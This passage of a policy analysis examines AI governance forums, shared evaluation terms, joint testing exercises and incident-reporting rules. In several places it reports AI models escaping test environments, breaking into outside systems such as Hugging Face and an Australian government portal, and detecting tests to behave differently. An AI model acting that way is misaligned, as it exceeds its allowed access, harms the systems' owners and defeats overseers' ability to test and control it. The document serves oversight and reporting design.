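Under the proposal discussed on 27 March, providers would answer questions about future risks roughly twice a year, and their answers would be pooled and anonymised. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit that surveys experts and skilled amateurs about future events, was involved. Involving it makes sense because it knows how to write questions with clear answers and doesn't sell AI models. Pooling gives limited anonymity when so few companies take part, and the wording of the questions could cause just as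 much trouble.

Imagine that five providers each give the chance that one of their own models will reach a certain risk level within a year. They answer 10, 20, 30, 60 and 80 per cent. The mean is 40 per cent, which sounds moderately worrying. But a regulator mainly wants to know whether any model will reach that level. If the five outcomes are independent, the chance is

1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.96.

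The companies use similar methods, so the outcomes probably aren't independent. But if the forecasts are right, the chance is at least 80 per cent, the highest single answer. An official who read only the mean would badly underestimate the danger.

An average works much better when everyone forecasts the same event. Suppose the question is whether any developer will reach the level, and the five companies give the same answers as before. A common scoring method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. If the event occurs, the pooled forecast of 0.4 scores 0.36, while the five individual scores average 0.428. If it doesn't occur, the figures are 0.16 and 0.228. The pooled forecast does better than the average individual forecast either way, because some of the individual errors cancel out. It may still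 do worse than the best individual forecast, and pooling won't help if all five companies overlook the same thing.

Guidance would also have to limit how a company can use the pooled forecast. If its own engineers expect to reach a dangerous level in three months, it shouldn't be able to tell the AI Office twelve months because that is the average. A company whose own forecast differs from the pooled one should have to explain why.

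CADE doesn't mention the forecasts in its account of the July meeting, and there appears to have been no public decision on them by early December. With two rounds a year, the first should have been due by about the end of September. Members may be working on the forecasts privately, or may have dropped them over competition law or cost. Outsiders can't tell which, though the taskforce could publish one line saying "adopted", "rejected" or "still under study" without revealing anything confidential.

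### When the chair can also fine the members

All four meetings took place before 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can now seek fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August.

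It has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the taskforce's most important signatories. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel contributed to requests for information about every instance in which the companies' models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. The taskforce could discuss how other developers should prevent the same failure, but there is no public sign that it has done so.

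The record so far covers only the period before the taskforce's chair could punish anyone. Companies may now speak less openly because a careless remark could lead to a formal request, or more openly if they would rather explain a problem early than answer for it later. The AI Office could encourage openness by choosing a chair who handles no enforcement cases and by stating in writing how it may use what companies say in meetings.

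### Agendas, speakers and dates

The AI Office doesn't need the taskforce for every question about the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal study published in October 2026, examines who inside a company should be responsible for systemic risk. It distinguishes overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and giving assurance about them. It also compares the Code with practice in other dangerous industries and ends with a checklist. A lawyer can do most of that from published texts, so members' time is better spent on questions that depend on what only they know.

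Safety and copyright should also have separate sessions, as they did in March. The July meeting combined them, although many signatories have no duties under the safety chapter and copyright lawyers have little to add on marginal risk. A smaller safety session would let frontier developers speak a little more freely.

The AI Office has a better format for questions on which outsiders know more. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces an online workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027. Experts apply by submitting a proposal, the AI Office combines the submissions into one document, and the experts selected can comment on it before the workshop. The questions are specific, such as how long a developer may delay publication of a finding. The taskforce could borrow this method and ask an evaluator and a developer for two pages each on the same question before each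 meeting. An outside speaker would then have something specific to respond to, and members would find it harder to spend the session on introductory slides.

The table gives a possible plan for a three-hour safety session.

| Minutes | Item | Who is present | Written result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Promises from the last meeting | Members | Each one marked done, late or dropped, with a new date if late |
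| 50 | Outside speaker and questions | Members and speaker | The speaker's paper, for publication |
| 90 | Draft guidance sent out two weeks earlier | Members with duties under the safety chapter | Proposed changes and remaining objections |
| 20 | Wording of the public summary | Members | A text ready for a final check for secrets |

The taskforce's meetings have been too irregular. It held four in 24 weeks and then apparently none for at least 20 weeks, during which several developers confirmed that models had escaped. Holding only the minimum of one meeting a year would let a promise go unchecked for a year. Four fixed dates a year would suit most subjects and give members less reason to wonder whether the forum still exists. The chair should also be able to call an extra session within a week of a serious incident.

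### What the public gets to read

According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office published its summary of the July meeting on 3 August, 17 days after the meeting. That is reasonably prompt, but the contents are a bigger problem. The summary is a short account of what officials presented, and readers can draw very different conclusions from it. CADE describes a discussion in which the AI Office urged restraint with marginal-risk clauses. Digital Magazin describes a meeting "mit echten Zähnen" (with real teeth), after which companies must document the rival model they cite and the AI Office may reject their evidence.

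CADE's version is safer to rely on, because taskforce members can discuss what the Code requires but their meetings can't create new legal duties. Digital Magazin also acknowledges that the AI Office has not yet presented a final method for judging such claims. A compliance officer could still waste weeks preparing for the stricter version. The AI Office could prevent this by labelling each point in its summaries as an existing duty, its own interpretation or an idea under discussion.

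Public accounts of the July meeting leave out much of what an outsider would need to judge it, including which companies attended, whether any objected, whether a member has used a marginal-risk clause, and what anyone promised to do next. Some of this could be sensitive in such a small group, but attendance and deadlines usually aren't.

British financial regulators publish much more about their own AI forum, the AI Consortium, which meets quarterly under the Chatham House Rule. *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) describes each group's work and records disagreements without names. For example, one member questioned whether complexity alone should make a system high-risk, since financial firms have long experience with complex models. The AI Office couldn't do the same for every item, because there are fewer frontier developers than banks and the banks weren't discussing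 escaped models. It could do so for copyright, monitoring methods and the meaning of the Code, where a member's objection usually reveals no valuable secrets.

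## Agreeing on shared terms and test methods

Detailed minutes are of little use if readers understand the words differently. Suppose a forum records that every developer will report "incidents" involving its "frontier models". One company may count only injuries as incidents, while another includes every time a model escapes a test environment. Both would be keeping the agreement, but the forum couldn't compare their reports.

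### The same word in different documents

In 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice*, a guide that government testing bodies wrote for outside evaluators. It describes frontier models as those with "cutting-edge capabilities". California's 2025 law on frontier developers instead sets a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations used in training. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

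Suppose a company finds a way to match the best models on every test using only 5 × 10²⁵ training operations. Evaluators would treat the result as a frontier model and the EU would presume it poses systemic risk, but the Californian definition wouldn't cover it. One advantage of counting operations is that a company knows the rough figure before training starts, whereas it learns about capabilities only afterwards. A forum can use either measure, but it should say which, especially if a company's seat depends on it.

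Differing definitions of "incident" cause more serious problems. Under the same Californian law, losing control of a frontier model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, though some kinds of deception by a model also count. Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) describes an October letter in which about 400 scientists asked for a registry of "significant security incidents". They wrote after the break-ins by escaped models, so they presumably want such cases included even if nobody is hurt. A year with five break-ins and no injuries could produce five entries in their registry and none under California's loss-of-control clause, which would mislead a minister who saw only the second figure.

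Developers also use the word "critical" differently. In Google DeepMind's safety framework, a model reaches a critical capability level when, without safeguards, it may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 uses "High" for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and reserves "Critical" for those that could open unprecedented new ones. Google DeepMind's "critical" is therefore often closer to OpenAI's "High". If a forum asked both companies how many of their models had reached a critical level, Google DeepMind might look more dangerous only because its threshold is lower.

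Technical staff have a less obvious version of the problem with refusal tests, which check whether a model declines harmful requests. The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy of biological-safety tests classes them as benchmarks, meaning standard sets of questions. The government testing bodies class them as red-teaming, which their guide doesn't cover. A developer could therefore report that it had followed the guide for all its benchmarks, even though the guide gives no advice on refusal tests.

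### The institutes' network and its joint tests

The bodies behind the guide have tried hardest to settle such differences. In November 2024 they founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the network had dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

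Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes began by testing a model together. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same public benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, and met weekly to compare notes. The table shows their scores, taken from the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

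| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (% correct) | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension (F1 score) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On the mathematics test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples, yet Singapore's first result implied an error rate of about 10%, and the American result less than 4%. No one could have found the cause from the published scores alone. The teams shared code and read the transcripts together, and found that the difference came from the limits on answer length and the software that extracted the final answer from the text.

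The reading test included questions that the text didn't answer, to see whether the model would make something up. The F1 score combines how many of the model's answers are right with how much of the right answer it finds. For this test, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The American institute asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time on detailed instructions, and its score was more than nine points higher than the British one. Neither score is wrong, since the American score was closer to the model's best performance and the British score to what a casual user might get. But if a regulator had required safeguards for any model scoring above 80, the choice of prompt would have decided whether this model needed them.

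The American institute also tested the model in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, so part of the gap may have come from the test.

The next exercise, in February 2025, therefore focused on languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The participants tested two open models in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Malay and Telugu, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime. Safeguards varied in strength between languages and kinds of harm. The reliability of the AI models that graded the answers varied in the same way, so speakers of each language had to check their grading.

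The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents and was the Network's largest so far, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. The two models' highest pass rates in any language were about 57 and 35 per cent, compared with about 99 per cent in the earlier test of conversations. The tests differed in models, topics and amounts of data, so the lower rates are only a hint that safeguards work less well once a model can act.

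The grading was less reliable than the pass rates make it look. Two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, and in most languages they were more lenient. At worst, if every disagreement were a failure that the judge missed, a model that humans passed in 400 of 1,000 cases would get about 630 passes from the judge that disagreed less often. The participants concluded that AI judges can't yet replace people for this work. They also found that reviewers have to read how an agent reached its result, because an agent may plan something unsafe but fail to carry it out.

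Britain led the part on cyber security. The British, Australian and EU teams set two open models hacking exercises and then varied the settings. Doubling the amount of text the models could process produced almost no extra successes. Making their answers more random worsened one model's results and hardly affected the other's. In 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, the models had run into bugs in the test software. They could still have solved those tasks another way, but their scores may understate what they can do. The teams advise trying several settings on a few tasks before a full test, letting each model process plenty of text, and checking that success was possible on every task.

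The United States helped lead the first exercise but is missing from the published lists of participants for February and July. The US institute, which is the closest to most of the developers, therefore did not contribute to the later lessons.

### What San Diego settled

The next step was a meeting that American officials hosted in San Diego in December 2025. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and choose settings that suit the question. They should check results for errors, report each evaluation separately, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. They should also state how uncertain the results are and consider different languages and cultures.

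Few people would dispute most of these rules. The rule on separate reporting is more demanding because the evaluator must also describe its elicitation, the work it did to bring out what the model can do. The reading test had shown how much elicitation can change a score.

Members and companies left five questions open. They couldn't settle whether every test needs a theory of how what it measures could lead to real harm, what to do first when money is short, how much to publish, or how flexible a report template should be. They agreed that evaluators should test whole systems, including tools and filters, but not on how to do it. Singapore, Canada and France have since published advice on three of these questions. The French institute, for example, recommends starting from the decision that a test will inform and running cheap tests first.

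### The guide of July 2026

The Network's guide turns the San Diego points into instructions for automated tests of language models. An evaluator first defines exactly what to measure, then looks for an existing benchmark and checks that it does measure that. A benchmark is no longer useful for comparing strong models once nearly all of them get nearly full marks. If the questions are public, the answers may have been in a model's training data.

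When comparing models, evaluators should score all answers in the same way but may use different prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. The Network also warns them not to tune prompts on the questions that produce the final score. As a starting point, they should experiment with two to five questions, use 70 to 80 per cent of the set for tuning, and keep 20 to 30 per cent unseen until the end.

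This protects the score from choices that would inflate it, but makes it less precise. If an evaluator keeps 50 of 200 questions for the final test and the model gets 80 per cent right, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. With all 200, it would be about 5.5. The guide treats the percentages as a rule of thumb because the number of questions kept matters more than their share of the total.

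Evaluators should also keep full logs, record the model's version and whether its safeguards were on, check AI judges against human ones, and look for signs that a model cheated or detected that it was being tested. Following these instructions would probably have prevented Singapore's 2024 error, or at least helped find it sooner.

The guide doesn't cover how to interpret results or how to test agents, safeguards, or a model's tendencies as opposed to its capabilities. An evaluator who followed it fully would have learned little about the kind of danger seen in the Hugging Face break-in. The Network refers readers to other guidance on agents and plans to make agents a focus of its next work.

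Companies had a say earlier than civil society did. Industry representatives attended the San Diego meeting. Civil society groups joined them in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), but the Network was completing the guide about then, so they had a better chance of influencing the next guide. Rebecca Finlay runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together. Her *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026) proposes linking the Network with the UN's scientific panel. That would give more countries a say in what to measure, since the Network has only one African member and doesn't include China or India.

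### From a workshop note to a standard

Workshops are a quicker way to discover that a term is unclear. In May 2026, RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, brought together about 40 people from developers, evaluators, cyber security and policy to discuss what access outside evaluators need. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that no shared operational definition of access exists. Participants thought that sending a model questions from outside is no longer enough, partly because models may detect a test and behave differently. They drew up a matrix that rates risks such as stolen passwords and leaked trade secrets as low, medium or high at each level of access.

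That is useful, but it is still a workshop note. Many speakers had already called for shared terminology at an October 2024 workshop held by researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy and other institutions. Forums can spend years agreeing that they need definitions if nobody is assigned to write them.

A drafter should describe things that two people could check. For access, these include which version of the model the evaluator gets, whether the evaluator can switch off safeguards or read the model's reasoning, which staff the evaluator can question, and how long the access lasts. Brundage and colleagues propose assurance levels that already attach some of these details to labels. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the level and type of access, so even a plain list would be an improvement.

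The Frontier Model Forum's issue briefs are drafts of this kind. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on biological-safety tests proposed three tiers for reporting results:

- The public gets the research question, general methods, main findings and limitations.
- Trusted networks also get detailed methods and full descriptions of the threat.
- Only those responsible for dealing with the risk get specific weaknesses, training data and private test sets.

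The tiers may change with the results. For example, a developer would normally name the model it tested, but not if that would direct attackers to a model with weak safeguards.

Even this careful draft uses a term, "trusted", that others use differently. The Forum's trusted networks can include other developers and important suppliers. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* uses "trusted actors" for governments, evaluation networks and oversight bodies, and treats the developer of the tested model as a separate audience. If an evaluator marks a file "for trusted recipients only", a rival developer may therefore wrongly think it is entitled to the file.

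Trial use can reveal such gaps before they do harm. Suppose two institutes use a draft definition of "incident" to sort the same 50 past events, and agree on 40 of them. That is 80 per cent, but if each counts 70 per cent of the events as incidents, they would agree on 58 per cent by chance (0.7² + 0.3²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

(0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52.

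So their agreement beat chance by only about half as much as it could have. The drafters should look at the ten disputed events, rewrite the definition and test it on new events.

A definition that survives this can go to a standards body, for instance through the preliminary drafts that NIST submits to private standards organisations. At the International Organization for Standardization, a draft usually needs the support of two thirds of the participating national members, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. The whole process often takes about three years, so a forum should publish its own dated version in the meantime and name someone to revise it.

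Evaluators can also agree without a standards body. According to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the Evals-Consensus project published guidance after a public consultation and a Delphi process, in which experts answer questions in several rounds and see a summary of each other's views between rounds. If the answers are anonymous, a junior researcher can disagree with a famous one more easily than in a meeting.

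### When agreement on words hides a dispute

Negotiators often settle on a vague phrase because each side can read its own view into it. The Network shows signs of this. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), which announced the San Diego results, says the American institute takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The British government spoke of public trust and shared scientific understanding. The two institutes endorsed the same eight points but may want different things from the results.

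Countries with different aims can still agree on a test method. For example, two countries can agree on how to measure a model's hacking skill even if one wants to restrict the model and the other wants to sell it. Dropping "safety" from the group's name may have helped keep the United States in it. Different aims cause trouble when members must decide what a score means, a question the guide does not address.

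Elicitation is a clearer case of a hidden dispute. At San Diego the institutes agreed that evaluators should describe their elicitation methods in their reports. The Frontier Model Forum's brief puts the details of those methods in the second tier, for trusted networks only, because a description of how to get more out of a model could help an attacker. According to a footnote, many experts wanted to make the details public, but there was no consensus. The Forum was writing about biology, where caution is easier to justify, and it would allow evaluators to publish the hours they spent. Still, a developer and an institute could both endorse "transparent evaluation" and then disagree about how much the first report should disclose. The footnote is more useful to a convenor than another sentence of agreed text because it identifies what the next meeting should discuss.

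Agreeing on test methods also doesn't guarantee that testers will have models to use them on. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report from October 2026, says that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American officials judged them secure. This may explain why Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from the British institute. The administration then relented. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, expected the tests to go ahead but said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Although Britain was coordinating the Network throughout, another member could still block Britain's access to models.

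Before anyone signs a shared definition, a forum can check whether members understand it the same way by asking each of them to apply it separately to the same few cases. For "incident", one case might be a model that escapes its test environment but doesn't reach anyone else's systems. If only half the members would report it, the host should publish the definition with that case marked as disputed.

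## Turning discussion into reports that improve each round

Once members agree on what counts as an incident, they can report incidents in a comparable form. In iterative reporting, the lessons from one round change what members must report in the next. The host writes a common template, the members fill it in, and somebody compares the answers. At the next meeting, members discuss the questions they answered vaguely or understood differently, and the host revises the template.

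Suppose a template asks six developers whether they test their safeguards, and all six answer yes. Those answers don't show how good the tests are, so for the next round the host asks how many attacks the testers tried and how many succeeded. Developer A reports 14 successes in 2,000 attacks, or 0.7 per cent, and developer B reports none in 50. This does not show that B's safeguard is better, because a safeguard that fails against 2 per cent of attacks would still stop all 50 more than a third of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The host should therefore set a minimum number of attacks for the following round.

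### Practices, models and incidents

A report on practices describes how a company manages risk in general, and one a year is usually enough. A model report gives the evidence on a single model and is most useful before release. An incident report alerts an authority that something has gone wrong, and it may be useless after a week. A host who combines all three in one annual form will get the model evidence after customers have the model, and incident reports months late.

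Companies also voluntarily share information with each other and with governments. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this information sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is continuous, goes in several directions and depends on trust. A developer might brief an agency on early results from its own red-teaming. Incident reporting starts only when an event meets defined criteria, and the company sends the information to an authority, usually because the law requires it. The Forum treats incident response, which means containing the damage, as a separate task because an authority that receives reports may not have the staff to act on them.

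The Forum wants narrow definitions of reportable incidents, since officials who receive too many trivial reports may miss the serious ones. It thinks voluntary sharing is generally better for near misses, but a near miss shared only among the Forum's members may never reach a government. The members have an interest in keeping the duty to report narrow because they would bear it, though their concern about volume is fair. A host could ask for individual reports on serious incidents and a yearly count of near misses by type, which would show trends without overwhelming officials.

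*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed experts, who rated incident reporting and the sharing of security information as the most effective measures across several kinds of risk, with 70 to 91 per cent agreement. Only 7.9 per cent of the experts worked in industry, so most would never have to file a report. Their answers are also predictions, since there was little incident reporting in AI to judge.

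### The first Hiroshima round

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, has run the largest experiment with reports on practices. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, it began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The G7 then asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, for a way to monitor whether these organisations follow the code. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations from ten countries tested a draft questionnaire in the summer of 2024.

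The OECD launched the finished version, with 39 questions in seven sections, in February 2025. The sections covered identifying risks, managing them, transparency, governance and incidents, the labelling of AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. Organisations could write as much or as little as they liked, about one model or everything they did.

OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists the 19 organisations in the first batch of reports. They include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as a small consultancy and a preparatory school, but not Meta or xAI. By late November there were 24 reports, nine from Japan and seven from the United States. Eighteen of the organisations had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten.

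In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) read all 24 reports and found them hard to compare. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, meaning organisations that use AI systems. A third of the reports relied heavily on links to other web pages, which their owners can change or delete after publication.

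The reports were also hard to check. Most organisations didn't separate what they already did from what they planned to do. They described red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Large developers under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than they could have and referred readers to policies they had already published. Smaller organisations tended to answer the questions directly.

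Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions for this. Many amounted to "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer in one sentence. On privacy, companies replied that they had policies, but few explained how they keep personal details out of training data. On risk, it would be better to ask who can stop a release and whether that person is also responsible for the product's sales.

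One of the analysis's writers had moved to Amazon by the time Brookings published it. That matters little for the criticisms, because anyone can check them against the published reports. The study's survey is weaker evidence because its 110 respondents came through LinkedIn, mailing lists and similar channels. About half of them knew of the framework but not in detail, and that may not be true of the field as a whole.

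OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* is more positive, calling the framework "a quiet but significant revolution". Several participants told the OECD that the exercise had helped their technical, legal and executive staff work out who was responsible for what. This is plausible, since answering 39 questions requires talking to colleagues. But only organisations that chose to report could describe this benefit. Fewer than half of the 17 that had helped to develop the framework submitted a report, and the others' reasons for not reporting would be at least as useful to the OECD.

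Participants strongly opposed any ranking of the reports because it could punish honesty. Their concern is reasonable, since a ranking by successful attacks would have put developer B above developer A, although A had tested far more thoroughly. But if nobody compares the reports, careful companies get no credit. A host can avoid both problems by publishing the companies' answers to each question side by side, with the conditions under which each company obtained its figures and no overall score.

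### What the second version changed

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The table shows the announced changes alongside the problems of the first round.

| Problem in the first round | Announced change |
|---|---|
| Organisations didn't know whether to answer as developers or deployers | Different questions for model developers, application developers and deployers |
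| Smaller organisations found the form too much work | A simpler form with more structure |
| The questions could fall behind the technology | Coverage of AI agents |
| Descriptions of tools were hard to follow up | A link to the OECD's catalogue of tools and metrics |
| Existing and planned measures were mixed together | None |
| Few answers contained figures | None |
| Readers couldn't tell which answers an outsider had checked | None |
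| Organisations from 13 countries that support the process couldn't take part | None |

The OECD has mostly made the form easier to fill in and has done less to make the answers easier to check. That makes sense if its main aim is to get more organisations to take part. By the launch, more than 50 had pledged to report, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, Cohere and the Paris transport operator RATP. Anthropic and Google, which reported in the first round, were not on the list, though they may have reported since. If they don't take part, a forum of frontier developers would learn less from the second round than from the first, even if the second is larger.

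Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the secretariat checks that an organisation submitting a report is eligible, that it has answered every question and that the links work, but doesn't verify the substance. An organisation can lose its listing if its conduct contradicts its report or its information proves false, but presumably someone outside the secretariat would have to discover this. The OECD can also ask for additional submissions between the yearly reports. The developers' admission in September 2026 that models had escaped their test environments was an obvious occasion to do so.

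The reporting cycle is also slow. Organisations had to submit by mid-April 2025 for the first round and by 1 September 2026 for the next analysis, more than 16 months later. That analysis does not appear to have come out by early December. A company that reported in June 2026, just after the launch, could not have mentioned the July break-in at Hugging Face. Bogen and colleagues suggest that a major incident or a large jump in capability should trigger an update.

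They also recommend a stable core of questions, plus sections that the OECD can replace. Without a core, readers can't tell whether a different answer reflects a change at the company or a change in the question. A forum might keep ten questions identical for three years and replace the rest whenever members find better ones.

### Reports owed under the Code of Practice

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must give the AI Office much more specific reports. For each of its most advanced models, a company must describe the model, explain why it considers the risks acceptable, document its tests and safeguards, and include any reports from outside evaluators. The report is due by the time the company puts the model on the European market, but a company acting in good faith may deliver it up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version on time.

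The company must update the report when something seriously weakens its argument that the risks are acceptable. Incidents should therefore lead to changes in model reports. If a company argued that its test environment was secure and a model then escaped from it, the company can't wait until its next release to revise that argument. For its most capable models, the company must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

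Serious incidents have their own deadlines, which run from the moment the company learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cyber security breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

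The company must send an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Frontier Model Forum worries that short deadlines produce unreliable reports because companies haven't yet found the cause. Reporting in stages largely solves this problem, since the company can correct its first report later.

A developer that refused to sign the Code, such as Meta, must still report serious incidents, because the AI Act itself requires providers of models with systemic risk to do so "without undue delay". The Act doesn't set a number of days, as the Code does, so there is more room for argument about whether a report was late.

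The Hiroshima reports are public, but the OECD doesn't verify them. The AI Office receives detailed evidence and has legal powers to ask for more, but the public gets at most a summary of the model reports, so only the AI Office can compare those reports. Once a year, it could tell the Signatory Taskforce where companies most often give too little detail, such as on how long outside evaluators had with a model, and revise its guidance after hearing why.

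### Promises with dates

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 sets up a feedback loop inside each company, which Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes as having four layers. Each company puts controls on its models during training and use, covering cyber security, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks independently. A committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

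The accord doesn't require a company to report anything to outsiders. It also doesn't name an agency to supervise it or define what an auditor must test. Its reports may well improve a company's own controls, but other developers and the government will learn only what the company chooses to share. The signers also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices, and those meetings would be the natural place to compare the auditors' findings.

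The 3 December meeting set deadlines of 31 December for the internal team and the auditor, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards. The board committee's review is also targeted for 31 January, but that date isn't firm. CNA reports that by 31 December each company will also announce a process for controls that keep models out of systems they aren't supposed to enter.

The auditors start a month before the standards have to exist. A full audit against those standards may have to wait until February, so the January board meetings will probably discuss plans more than results. The auditors can use the first month to tell the company which draft standards nobody could check. For example, they couldn't check "robust monitoring", but they could check "a person reviews every alert about an outside connection within 24 hours" by comparing the alerts with the times of the reviews.

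Participants at the next meeting should ask for evidence that each promise was kept. For the December deadline, that means the auditor's name, the scope of the contract and whether the auditor can see models the company uses only internally. Otherwise a company could meet the deadline by hiring a firm to review one public product. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a passage saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Lawmakers considering that would want to know which companies met the deadlines and what the audits covered.

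The Paris Call of 9 November is less definite. Its signatories agreed to work on a public directory of non-sensitive information from risk assessments, in a standard format that would let readers compare models (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). They also promised early warning of serious cyber incidents and losses of control over AI. Libnanews (2026) notes that the Élysée's announcement gives no timetable and no sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he has nothing against the text but that it won't work without regulators to follow it up.

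NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) lists both OpenAI and Hugging Face as signatories. Four civil society organisations also signed, including SaferAI, which assesses developers' risk management. These organisations could start the follow-up themselves by publishing which signatories have supplied results.

The directory's usefulness depends heavily on who decides what is too sensitive to include. If developers decide alone, they will be tempted to submit good results and withhold bad ones. The signatories could agree on a list of tests and require an entry for every model on every test, with the word "withheld" where a company won't publish the result. Readers would at least see the gaps. The Paris text sets no date for any of this. The British prime minister, who took part without signing, wants AI to be prominent in Britain's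 G20 presidency in 2027, and the signatories could make that year's summit the deadline for the first entries.

### The Australian portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The government therefore found out 72 to 101 days after the entry, depending on the exact date in June. OpenAI took 32 to 91 days to learn of the entry and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government.

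In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no public information about how OpenAI would report a serious incident. OpenAI may have had an internal procedure, but an Australian official would not have known who would call or how soon.

None of the existing arrangements would reliably have carried the news to Canberra:

- A Hiroshima report comes once a year, so it is a place to explain an incident afterwards.
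- The Frontier Model Forum's channel could have warned other developers to check their own agents, but governments don't receive what its members share.
- If the intrusion counted as a serious cyber security breach under the EU's Code, OpenAI owed the AI Office a report within five days of learning about it. But that report would have gone to Brussels.
- The White House accord and the Paris Call didn't exist yet. The accord has no duty to notify victims, and Australia hasn't signed the Paris Call.

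Laws on reporting hacks don't help much here either, because they usually require the hacked organisation to make the report, and it can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed.

OpenAI should have contacted the Australian government's cyber security centre directly, within 24 hours of having good reason to believe that its agent had got into the portal. A fuller written report could have followed within 72 hours. EU law sets these two deadlines for significant cyber incidents at essential services such as power companies. The first notice needs only the portal's address, the time of entry, what the agent is known to have done, and the name of an engineer who can answer questions. The government would then have heard by 1 September, even if OpenAI had learned of the intrusion on the last day of August.

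When a company finds something odd in its logs, the portal's owner may be able to settle the question faster because it has logs too. That is a reason to tell the owner before the company is sure. Checking a false alarm might take the owner's staff a day, while silence can leave a weakness open for weeks. OpenAI could have sent other developers a technical warning at the same time, under a label that kept the portal's name out of it.

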